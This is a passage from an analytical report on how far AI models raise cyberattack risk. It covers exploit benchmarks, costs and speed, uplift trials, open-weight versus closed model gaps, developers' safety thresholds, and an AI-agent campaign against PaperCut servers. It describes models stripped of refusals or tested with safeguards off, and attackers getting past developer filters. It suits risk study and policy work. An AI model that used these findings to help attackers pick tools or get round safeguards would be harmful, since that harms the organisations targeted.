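Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and fully exploited one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Such ratings reflect a judgment about human attackers, and owners rely on that judgment when they use the ratings to decide which patches can wait.

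Neither half of the study tested a complete attack on a stranger's computer. For Firefox, the researchers ran the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser and its protections. The Windows exploits give full control to someone who already has a limited account on the machine, so an attacker would first need another way to get that access.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the Linux kernel

OpenAI has reported the largest numbers. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities. The company released the model in November 2026 to a small group of approved customers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and produced working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had exploited 166 with the same set-up.

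OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that found vulnerabilities itself, then exploited them and wrote patches. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, so this was only partly a test of known flaws. The results still bear on Tallyroom, because exploiting a flaw after finding it is much the same task as exploiting one after reading about it.

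Like the Windows exploits, these give more power to someone who already has access to the machine. They would help an intruder who had broken into one account on a shared server, but not someone with no access to an account.

OpenAI also ran its models on ExploitGym. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-5.5's 120 exploits in May amount to 13%. OpenAI may have used different time limits or defenses from those in the May test, so better models may not account for all of the rise since then.

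### An open-weight model against six versions of Firefox

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber, so tests of those models are a poor guide to what a thief can use. The research organization Epoch AI therefore tested GLM 5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August 2026. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe the experiment, which they designed to resemble an attack by an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources.

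The experiment used Firefox's patch gap. Fixes still enter the browser's public code before the update ships, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, labels them as ordinary improvements. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that the model received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the day that version came out. It was told to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and then worked without help. It had to identify which changes fixed security flaws and choose which of those flaws to exploit.

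GLM 5.3 had to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Such an attack could expose saved passwords. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. It had 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took about 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

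Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, far more than $6,000. The total included preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, and it comes to about $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to pay some of this, though perhaps not all, since criminals do not need to keep their experiments away from real websites. But they would pay it only once, and could then attack each new version for about $1,000.

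The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying the same approach against Chrome, but it failed. They do not treat this failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They expected one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, within weeks.

The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a separate, unpublished vulnerability. The flaws revealed by the fixes gave the model limited control over the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it away from the visitor's files. The model used the unpublished vulnerability to get past those protections, and it found that vulnerability again in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. The researchers think similar attacks on that version would be at least much harder, but they don't know whether such attacks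 are impossible.

In those versions, the model exploited a known flaw that had a public fix and a previously unknown flaw that did not. An attacker might not need the second flaw if a program had weaker protections. Tallyroom's flaw already lets a stranger read the records, so a thief would not have to find another.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, had judged a month earlier that GLM 5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. In ExploitGym's May results, the open-weight GLM 5.1 had exploited four of 898 flaws with the defenses off. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but anyone relying on the May result would have badly underestimated open-weight models by October.

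### What an exploit costs

The costs in these tests do not all include the same work.

| Test | Target | Cost per exploit | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | 15 known flaws, mostly in web applications | $8.80 | Successful and failed attempts |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 898 flaws, defenses off | $23 | Successful attempts only |
| Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview | Windows kernel | About $2,000 | $15,700 in charges, divided by eight exploits |
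| Ament and colleagues, GLM 5.3 | Six versions of Firefox | About $1,000 | The attack, but not the earlier research |
| OpenAI, its cyber model | Linux kernel | About $1,280 | Finding, exploiting and patching the flaw |

The last figure comes from *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026); OpenAI gives a total of $1.2 million for the run. The $23 figure for GPT-5.5 is the most misleading because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The average across the whole set was $34.55 per flaw, so all 898 attempts cost about $31,000. The model exploited 120 flaws, so that is about $260 per exploit, 11 times the figure in the table. An attacker might pay only $23 per exploit by trying only the flaws that would work, but nobody can reliably identify those in advance.

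Costs appear to have risen between 2024 and 2026 because the later targets, browsers and operating systems, were much harder and are among the best-defended software there is. Tallyroom's flaw, which lets a stranger read records without a password, is more like the web flaws in the 2024 test. A current model might therefore exploit it for far less than $1,000, though nobody has measured the cost for a program like Tallyroom.

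Estimating the saving also requires knowing what the work costs without the models, and there is little evidence on that. If the three weeks in the research that Murphy and Stone cite mean 120 hours of work, a specialist's exploit would cost $6,000 at the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed. With a model, a $2,000 Windows exploit would cost a third of that, and a $1,000 Firefox exploit a sixth. The true saving is probably larger, because someone who can write a Windows exploit can usually charge more than $50 an hour. But this is a rough guess, because the older research covered different flaws.

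Hiring a specialist also requires finding one who is willing to help with a crime. A thief with $6,000 may not know any, but anyone can download GLM 5.3.

### How fast, and how reliably

The evidence on speed is stronger. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in under an hour, 18 days before users would have received the fix. It produced all eight in about 12 hours. Its slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). In the earlier example with invented numbers, about 9,960 machines were still unpatched when the tool had an exploit ready after four hours. If the tool had taken the 48 hours that Epoch AI allowed, the number would be about 9,550. At that patching rate, once an exploit takes days rather than weeks, producing it faster exposes few additional machines.

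Xiao and colleagues compare these times with past attacks. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after the patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws. These gaps show how much time defenders used to have, but not how long the work took, since an attacker may have started late or waited for a good moment.

The times in the Anthropic study also exclude the work of identifying the security fixes, because the researchers had already picked them out and given them to the model. A real attacker has to do that work first. Epoch AI's experiment included it, which makes its slower times more realistic.

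Reliability can mean two things here. One is how often a model succeeds when it tries to build an exploit. The other is how often the finished exploit works on a victim. Only the second need worry the attacker much once the attack begins, because failures during development happen on the attacker's own computer, where no victim will notice them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

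chance of at least one exploit in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If every flaw were equally hard to exploit, GPT-4's average success rate of 40% per attempt would give it a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The actual figure was 87%, because some flaws were much harder than others and the model failed on them every time. For the rest, the model's unreliability mostly just makes an exploit more expensive, because it takes more attempts.

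Xiao and colleagues ran three models 50 times on each of the 18 Firefox flaws to measure consistency. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws in all 50 runs, while Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. The runs tested only whether the models could trigger a flaw, and the models fail more often at exploiting one.

It also matters whether the attacker can choose the flaw. In the ExploitGym and Anthropic tests, the researchers chose the flaw, and the model had to exploit that one to succeed. Epoch AI let the model use any recent fix, so the model could drop a difficult flaw and try another. It succeeded on all six Firefox versions, which is good evidence that somebody who wants to attack Firefox can find a way, but does not mean that a model can exploit any particular flaw in it. The thief has only one published flaw to use in Tallyroom, so the lower success rates from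 the ExploitGym and Anthropic tests are the fairer comparison.

AI models may score high on old flaws partly because they have memorized them. GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which OpenAI based GPT-6 Cyber, scored 100% on the ExploitBench test but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt version may also be harder in other ways. Nobody has published an exploit for Tallyroom that a model could repeat, so 39% is the more relevant score.

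### How much skill an attacker still needs

Skilled people ran these tests, built the environments in which the models worked, and checked the results. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise", but they did not give the task to anyone without expertise.

Anthropic reports that engineers at the company with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. Finding and exploiting a new flaw is harder than exploiting a known one. But engineers at an AI company are good at programming and at getting results from models, and Anthropic does not report how many others tried and failed.

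Epoch AI's experiment is closer to the thief's situation, because the model chose its own flaws and worked without help after the first instruction. Someone still had to build the environment, and most of the $100,000 went to that work and to earlier trials. If a skilled person packaged such a set-up and sold or shared it, its users would need much less skill than its creator.

An unskilled attacker also needs access to a capable model. To use the best closed models, the attacker has to get past the developer's restrictions and filters. Using an open-weight model instead mostly means waiting for one to catch up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months in mid-2026.

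### What remains after the exploit works

None of these models faced a defender. In the ExploitGym tests, a model could crash its target and have it restored any number of times. On a company's server, repeated crashes might alert an administrator, who could disconnect the machine or install the patch. An attacker can avoid some of these crashes by practicing on a private copy of the program, but the victims' servers may have different settings, and a network monitor may recognize the attack.

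An attacker also has to find victims and get the exploit to them. Xiao and colleagues note that their study leaves out the costs of both, as well as the cost of avoiding detection. The Firefox attack works only on people who visit the attacker's page. For Tallyroom, the thief would have to find out which servers on the internet run the program and which of those are still unpatched.

Attackers still have work to do after the first break-in. In these experiments, a model succeeded when it read one protected file or gained control of one test machine. A thief who had done the same to 3,000 firms would still have to find the bank details among their records, sell them and avoid arrest. If those steps cost $10,000, cutting the price of the exploit from $6,000 to $1,000 would reduce the total cost by less than a third, from $16,000 to $11,000. The saving would be much larger if the model could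 also do the later work, but these tests did not measure whether it could.

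## How is the added risk measured, and compared with what?

To measure how much risk a model's release adds, analysts have to estimate what attackers could have done without the model and how many more of them will succeed with it. A model that writes a working Firefox exploit for $1,000 is clearly capable, but that price alone doesn't show the added risk. Analysts rate individual flaws, run trials of people with and without a tool, compare one model with another, or turn test scores into expected losses. All of these methods need a baseline, which can affect the result more than the choice of method does.

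### Scores that rise when an exploit appears

Companies with more software flaws than they can fix at once often use published scores to decide which to patch first. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score describes the flaw, including how an attacker can reach it and what damage it allows. A separate metric, exploit maturity, describes the exploits available to attackers.

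The version 4.0 specification of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* gives this metric three levels. A flaw is "Unreported" if the person scoring it knows of no attacks, public exploit code, or public tools that make attacks easier. It is "Proof-of-Concept" if exploit code is public but there are no known attacks or tools that simplify them. It is "Attacked" if someone has reported attacks, or if a tool that simplifies them, such as an exploit toolkit, is available publicly or privately.

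An easy-to-use tool is therefore enough for the top level, even if nobody has reported an attack. FIRST, the US nonprofit that manages the system, explains that easy-to-use public exploit code "increases the number of potential attackers by including those who are unskilled." The scoring rules treat the flaw and the means of exploiting it as separate inputs.

For example, on February 12, 2025, Palo Alto Networks disclosed a flaw in its firewalls that let a stranger who could reach the management page get past the login. An early version of the company's advisory, *CVE-2025-0108 PAN-OS*, gave the flaw a base score of 8.8 but an overall score of 7.8, because exploit code was public and the company knew of no malicious use.

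Attacks began almost at once. SecurityWeek reports that the monitoring firm GreyNoise detected the first attempts on February 13, and that by February 18 they had come from nearly 30 internet addresses. According to TechTarget's *Palo Alto Networks PAN-OS vulnerability exploited in the wild*, the attackers used a publicly available exploit. Palo Alto Networks then changed the exploit maturity to "Attacked", which raised the overall score to 8.8 but left the base score unchanged. The company also raised its suggested urgency from moderate to the highest level.

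The score rose because of the reported attacks, so the case does not isolate the effect of publishing the exploit. Exposure affected the score more than exploit maturity did. The score was 2.7 points lower (5.1 instead of 7.8) for customers who let only one tightly controlled computer reach the management page, while the change in exploit maturity added one point.

A one-point rise in CVSS does not correspond to any particular number of extra break-ins. CVSS also assumes the worst level of exploit maturity if nobody fills it in, so news of an exploit cannot raise that score. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates only the base metrics and offers a calculator for the rest, so a Tallyroom owner who looked up the flaw there would find the same score before and after somebody released an exploit.

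The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) explains that its first version used logistic regression, a statistical method in which each piece of evidence multiplies the odds. As an invented example, suppose that a public exploit multiplies the odds by five. A flaw with a 1% chance of attack has odds of 1 to 99, which become 5 to 99, or a chance of about 4.8%. A flaw that started at 30% would rise to about 68%. Later versions use a more complex model but still take available exploits into account. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the inputs to EPSS include exploits in public collections such as Metasploit.

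EPSS learns from correlations in past attacks, so it can predict attacks well without showing how many of them a public exploit caused.

Neither system suits a general AI model very well, because both rate one flaw at a time. If somebody released a model that could exploit thousands of known flaws, public exploit collections would not change that day, and EPSS scores might not change until exploits or attacks appeared. Under CVSS, a strict reader could count the model as a public tool that simplifies attacks. Every flaw the model could exploit would then move to "Attacked", and the metric would no longer help owners choose which of those flaws to patch first.

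### Trials with and without the tool

A controlled trial measures the effect of a tool on people more directly. One group attempts a task with the tool and another attempts it with existing resources, and the researchers compare the results:

uplift = (success rate with the tool) − (success rate without it)

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes such trials as a way to compare AI assistance with alternatives like search engines. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

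In an early trial reported in *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), Meta tested its open-weight model Llama 3 405B with 62 employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. They attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a similar one with the model as well. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Practice from the first challenge should, if anything, have made the model look more helpful than it was.

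But a trial of this size can easily miss an effect that matters. Suppose a tool doubles novices' success rate from 10% to 20%. If 10,000 novices tried the tool on real targets, that increase would mean 1,000 more successes. In a trial with 30 novices in each group, the researchers would expect three successes without the tool and six with it. The standard error of the difference would be about nine percentage points, nearly as large as the effect, so they would usually find no significant uplift. They would need about 200 people in each group to detect the effect four times out of five.

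The number of people who would use the tool matters as much as its effect on each of them, but a trial measures only that effect. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers have not settled how to treat uplift spread across many novices compared with uplift that lets a single attacker do great damage. Trial volunteers may also differ from criminals, who can spend weeks on a task and choose their own targets.

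Trial results also go out of date quickly. Meta tested a model from 2024, when open-weight models could not exploit any of the 15 known flaws in Fang and colleagues' test, so its result is not evidence about the open-weight models of 2026.

As models need less human help, a test of the model alone comes closer to measuring uplift. A novice who cannot write an exploit has a success rate near zero without the tool. If the model does all the work, the novice's success rate with the tool is close to the model's own. A trial would still show whether novices can set the model up, notice when it has gone wrong, and use what it produces. Anthropic's engineers without security training had a working exploit by morning, which suggests that novices may be able to do this, but nobody compared them with similar engineers who lacked the model.

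The baseline has also become harder to define. In 2024 internet access mostly meant search engines and websites, but in 2026 it also lets people download a capable model. Researchers who forbid such downloads measure what AI adds, while those who allow them measure what the new tool adds to the AI that people already have.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Comparing models with each other is cheaper than recruiting people. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on two kinds of test.

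One test was a set of 70 short tasks, including finding and exploiting flaws, analyzing programs and breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, the best open-weight model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

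The other was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for a step or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks had no defenders.

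The open-weight models were also much cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results on short tasks | Gap in release dates | Cost per task, open-weight | Cost per task, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

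An attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, and running an open-weight model on one's own machines might cost more or less. Even so, a release can add risk by making an existing capability cheaper, which a comparison of test scores alone would not show.

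The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found the model about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, is similar to attacking a program with a known vulnerability. It gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, together with the patch for each. The score is the share of 16 milestones, from triggering a flaw to taking full control, that the model reaches across all the flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

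Models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2, and scored more than twice as high. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. GLM 5.3 came out in August and built working attacks on Firefox that autumn, so a comparison like this can quickly go out of date.

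The gap in months is most useful for estimating how long a developer could delay attackers' access by keeping a model closed. It does not measure how much harm attackers would do with that access.

### From test scores to expected losses

A score of 21% or 57% does not translate directly into a number of break-ins. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks often do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact. Quantitative risk models are meant to make that link.

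*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which the nonprofit SaferAI produced, is the most detailed attempt. Its estimators judge how a given score on a set of test problems would change each of the four factors in the equation below. A computer then combines the estimates many times over, drawing different values from each expert's range, to produce a range of expected losses. In the simplest version:

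expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose that without a new model, 25 groups each attack ten Tallyroom users a year, succeed 5% of the time, and cause a loss of $20,000 per success. The expected loss is $250,000 a year. Experts then judge that a model with a certain test score would raise the number of groups to 40, the attempts per group to 12 and the chance of success to 8%, but leave the loss per success unchanged. The expected loss becomes $768,000 a year, about three times the original, although no single factor rises by more than 60%.

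Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the three increases could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true result could be anything from a tenfold rise to a slight fall. A bad guess about how a test score affects criminals carries through to the result, and experts have very few past cases to learn from. In practice, such a model is better for finding which assumption matters most than for producing a figure for a budget.

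This uncertainty partly explains why developers usually define limits by capability rather than risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that risk thresholds measure what people care about but are hard to apply reliably, whereas a developer can test a capability directly. Somebody still has to judge how dangerous the capability is.

### Three answers for the same tool

Suppose a developer plans to release an open-weight model that would give an unskilled thief a 30% chance of building a working Tallyroom exploit within a week. All the numbers in this example are invented. How much risk the model adds depends on the alternative it is compared with.

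| Baseline | Thief's chance without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 29 percentage points |
| Best open-weight model already public | 25% | 5 percentage points |
| Closed model with working safeguards | 3% | 27 percentage points |

Each of these answers is valid. Comparing with no AI shows how much all the AI available to the thief has changed the danger, which helps a government decide how much to spend on defense. Comparing with existing open-weight models shows how much this one release changes the danger, which is what the developer most needs to know. Comparing with a closed model shows how much danger the developer would add by publishing the weights instead of selling access.

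When all these alternatives are available at once, the thief will use the best one. The 27-point figure would therefore overstate the risk the release adds, since a thief refused by the closed model could use the older open-weight model and have a 25% chance.

A fair comparison also measures the open-weight model against the closed model as an attacker could actually use it, allowing for any safeguards the attacker could get around. CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards turned off, to learn the most they could do. Ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on, so comparing GLM-5.2's 21% with Mythos Preview's 57% could understate what the open-weight model adds for attackers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws without OpenAI's filters and none with them.

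Safeguards on an open-weight model matter much less in this comparison. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose. CAISI adds that people who run the model themselves can remove its refusals.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this choice in August 2025, when it was about to release the open-weight model gpt-oss. Before deciding, the company trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch.

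The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. They trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a test system to find hidden text. They then tested it on harder professional challenges and on attacks against simulated networks.

With the extra training, the score on professional challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3. On the simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Removing gpt-oss's refusals didn't help because the original had never refused a task in the cyber tests. Most of its failures came from problems such as poor time management rather than a lack of security knowledge.

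The model could make up for some of this with repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They thought that well-resourced attackers might manage that many on their own computers, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss posed a small marginal risk, and OpenAI published the model. They used different baselines for the two subjects. In biology they compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from other developers, and gpt-oss did slightly better on some tests. They had not retrained the other models for harm, so they probably underestimated what an adversary could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

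The only baseline for cybersecurity was o3. It refused only 0.7% of the time in the tests, so it was at least partly available to attackers. But OpenAI could monitor o3's users, ban them or withdraw the model, and it could do none of this with gpt-oss. Scoring below o3 shows that gpt-oss did not extend what the best AI could do, but not what it added beyond the open-weight models that a banned customer could already download.

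The researchers also focused on advanced attackers who want to expand their operations, because they expected those attackers to cause most catastrophic harm. The Tallyroom thief, by contrast, needs help with one known flaw. The model did well on the easiest challenges, set at high-school level, but struggled with the harder ones, so the tests don't show how much it could have helped such a thief. OpenAI also had an interest in finding a small marginal risk, though few other developers have published a test of this kind.

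### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues cautioned that risk could reach a dangerous level over a series of releases even if no single release caused a clear jump, so they recommended considering absolute risk as well.

To see how this could happen, suppose that criminals break into 1,000 small firms a year, and that each new open-weight model raises the number by 10% over the level that the previous one produced. After n releases the yearly number is

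1,000 × 1.1ⁿ

Each developer compares its model with the best one already public and reports, correctly, that it adds 10%.

| Release | Break-ins per year | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,100 | 10% | 10% |
| 4th | 1,464 | 10% | 46% |
| 8th | 2,144 | 10% | 114% |
| 12th | 3,138 | 10% | 214% |

If every developer had a rule against releasing a model that added more than 15% to the number of break-ins, all 12 models would pass, and break-ins would more than triple. If a regulator had instead set a fixed limit of 2,000 break-ins a year in advance, the seventh release would bring the total to 1,949 and the eighth would exceed the limit.

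A fixed limit also has a problem, because the developer of the eighth model could fairly complain that its model added only 195 break-ins and that the other seven caused far more of the increase. Someone has to decide how to divide the increase still allowed under the limit among developers, and no single company can do that for the others.

The real steps have been larger than 10%, if anything. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without help. By July 2026, an open-weight model could get about a third of the way through AISI's simulated 32-step attack. The simulations were different, so the comparison is inexact. But a developer who used the latest open-weight model as the baseline in 2026 started from a much higher level than OpenAI had a year earlier.

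### Does withholding a tool achieve anything?

The drifting baseline does not prove that a developer should withhold a model. If an equally good tool is already free, attackers will use that one. Withholding the model would then prevent almost no attacks and lose whatever good the release would have done. This is true even though the total risk is too high, because withholding the model would not lower it.

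This reply is convincing when the free tool is about as capable, cheap and easy to use as the tool in question, and the same attackers can get it. The free tool must also stay available. An open-weight model meets this condition because nobody can take it back, but other tools might not.

The reply is much weaker when the equivalent does not exist yet. Holding a model back can still prevent harm even if, as developers sometimes argue, a rival will soon release something similar. In the example above, if the eighth developer holds back its model and another releases the same capability a month later, the delay prevents about 16 break-ins. A six-month delay would prevent nearly 100. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards.

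The benefit of the delay depends on what owners do with the time. In the original Tallyroom story, the number of unpatched machines halves about every 68 days. If thieves get a suitable tool on the day the patch appears, all 10,000 machines are still vulnerable, compared with about 2,200 if they get it five months later. But the delay helps only with flaws that the maker has already published. Once the tool is out, thieves can use it against the next flaw from the first day, so the benefit lasts only if owners also use the five months to learn to patch faster.

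Another problem is that developers may all release models because each expects the others to, even if none would have done so alone. Each can be right about the marginal risk of its own release, and the total risk can still reach a level that all of them would have rejected.

### What developers' safety frameworks compare with

Developers now write their own rules about added risk in frontier safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. The frameworks list capabilities that would lead the company to add safeguards or delay a release. Many of their measures are voluntary.

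The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cybersecurity thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The wording of a threshold determines whether a rival's release can change the result.

| Developer | Threshold, in brief | Would a rival's release change the comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material uplift to a moderately skilled attacker, beyond other public research or tools | Yes, because a rival's public tool becomes part of the baseline |
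| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Probably, depending on what "additional" means |
| OpenAI, "High" level | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Possibly, if a rival's tool has already removed them |
| Meta, first cyber outcome | Automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network | Yes, because Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" the break-in |

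Amazon's wording allows the drift in the example above, because its models could grow more capable without crossing the threshold as long as public tools improved just as fast. Meta's condition has a similar effect, since a model does not uniquely enable an attack that a rival's public model already makes possible. A threshold based only on the model's capabilities would avoid the drift, but the developer might then have to restrict a model even when attackers could freely download an equivalent.

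Some frameworks have explicitly accounted for rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, still in use in January 2026, allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could do so only if it judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

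OpenAI's conditions are stricter than a marginal-risk test, since the company had to consider the overall risk and not just its own share. But the requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the least careful rival's changes as that rival's safeguards change, and OpenAI judged the overall risk itself. Words such as "meaningfully" also leave much room for interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the same problem with "significant" uplift and suggests that developers agree on a definition.

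The thresholds also focus on harder attacks than the one Tallyroom faces. Nearly every member treats the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities as a major warning sign, and several frameworks emphasize attacks on well-protected targets. Tallyroom's flaw is public, and the 4,000 unpatched firms are poorly protected. A model that only wrote cheap exploits for known flaws could cause many small break-ins without breaking into any fully patched network. Microsoft's "Critical" level comes closer to covering such a model, because it includes meaningfully helping a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major vulnerabilities, and does not require those vulnerabilities to be unknown.

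## Has the added capability led to more harm in practice?

In the late summer of 2026, one attacker used AI agents to exploit two flaws that a software maker had just disclosed, carrying out hundreds of small break-ins within three days. The campaign leaves little doubt that attackers now use AI against known flaws on a large scale. It is much harder to tell whether AI has increased the total harm, and people who followed the events disagree.

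### PaperCut in 2026

PaperCut is a program that schools and companies use to track and charge for printing, and many run it on their own servers, as Tallyroom's users do. On August 27, 2026, its maker published an advisory about two flaws. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company confirmed attackers were already exploiting them and released emergency patches. The first attacks began while the flaws were still unknown vulnerabilities, and the advisory made them known.

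GreyNoise reconstructed what another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, did next. The attacker started work on the afternoon of August 31, used AI to write and test exploits, and broke into a first victim, in Australia, just under four hours later. About two hours after that, the attacker had full control of the victim's network. The main campaign began the next morning, when hundreds of AI agents got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September 2, the attacker had broken into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries.

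The agents ran on a model from DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight V4-Pro. The attacker connected the model to OpenAI's Codex software but did not use OpenAI's models.

GreyNoise saw the attacker steal login details from 280 of the servers but take full control of the network at only 12 of the organizations, or 3%. Good defenses may explain some of the difference, and a commercial firewall did stop at least one attempt. But the attacker also left many victims alone after the first break-in. When the attacker did take full control, the process lasted between five and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at one American high school.

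Full control is also a strict measure of harm. A thief who wants the bank details in Tallyroom needs only the server it runs on, so all 440 break-ins would be successes for that thief.

Schools and other educational organizations owned 204 of the servers. GreyNoise thinks this reflects who buys PaperCut rather than any interest the attacker had in schools. As in Herley's scalable attacks, attacking more victims takes almost no extra effort, so even a school with little worth stealing becomes a target.

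The attacker was experienced. GreyNoise had been tracking one of the internet addresses involved since early July because of attacks on other companies' products. The attacker also had a list of 28 countries to avoid, left over from earlier campaigns. (The agents did not follow it reliably, and 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on the list.) The campaign is therefore evidence about what AI adds for an experienced attacker, but only weak evidence about what it adds for the Tallyroom thief.

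### PaperCut in 2023

Attackers had exploited a different PaperCut flaw three years earlier, before AI agents could do this kind of work. PaperCut's maker released a patch in March 2023. The FBI dates the first attacks to mid-April in *Malicious Actors Exploit CVE-2023-27350 in PaperCut MF and NG* (2023), published with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The first customer report came on April 18, according to TechTarget's *Bl00dy ransomware gang targets schools via PaperCut flaw*.

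In early May, a gang calling itself Bl00dy used the flaw to get into the networks of schools and other educational organizations. In some cases it stole data, encrypted the victims' files and demanded payment. Rapid7 (2023) reports that Microsoft was tracking several Iranian state-sponsored groups that also used the flaw. The FBI and CISA give no total number of victims, but Rapid7 says that under 2,000 vulnerable servers were on the internet that April.

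| | 2023 flaw | 2026 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Fix published | March | Late August |
| Attacks before the fix | None reported by the FBI | Yes |
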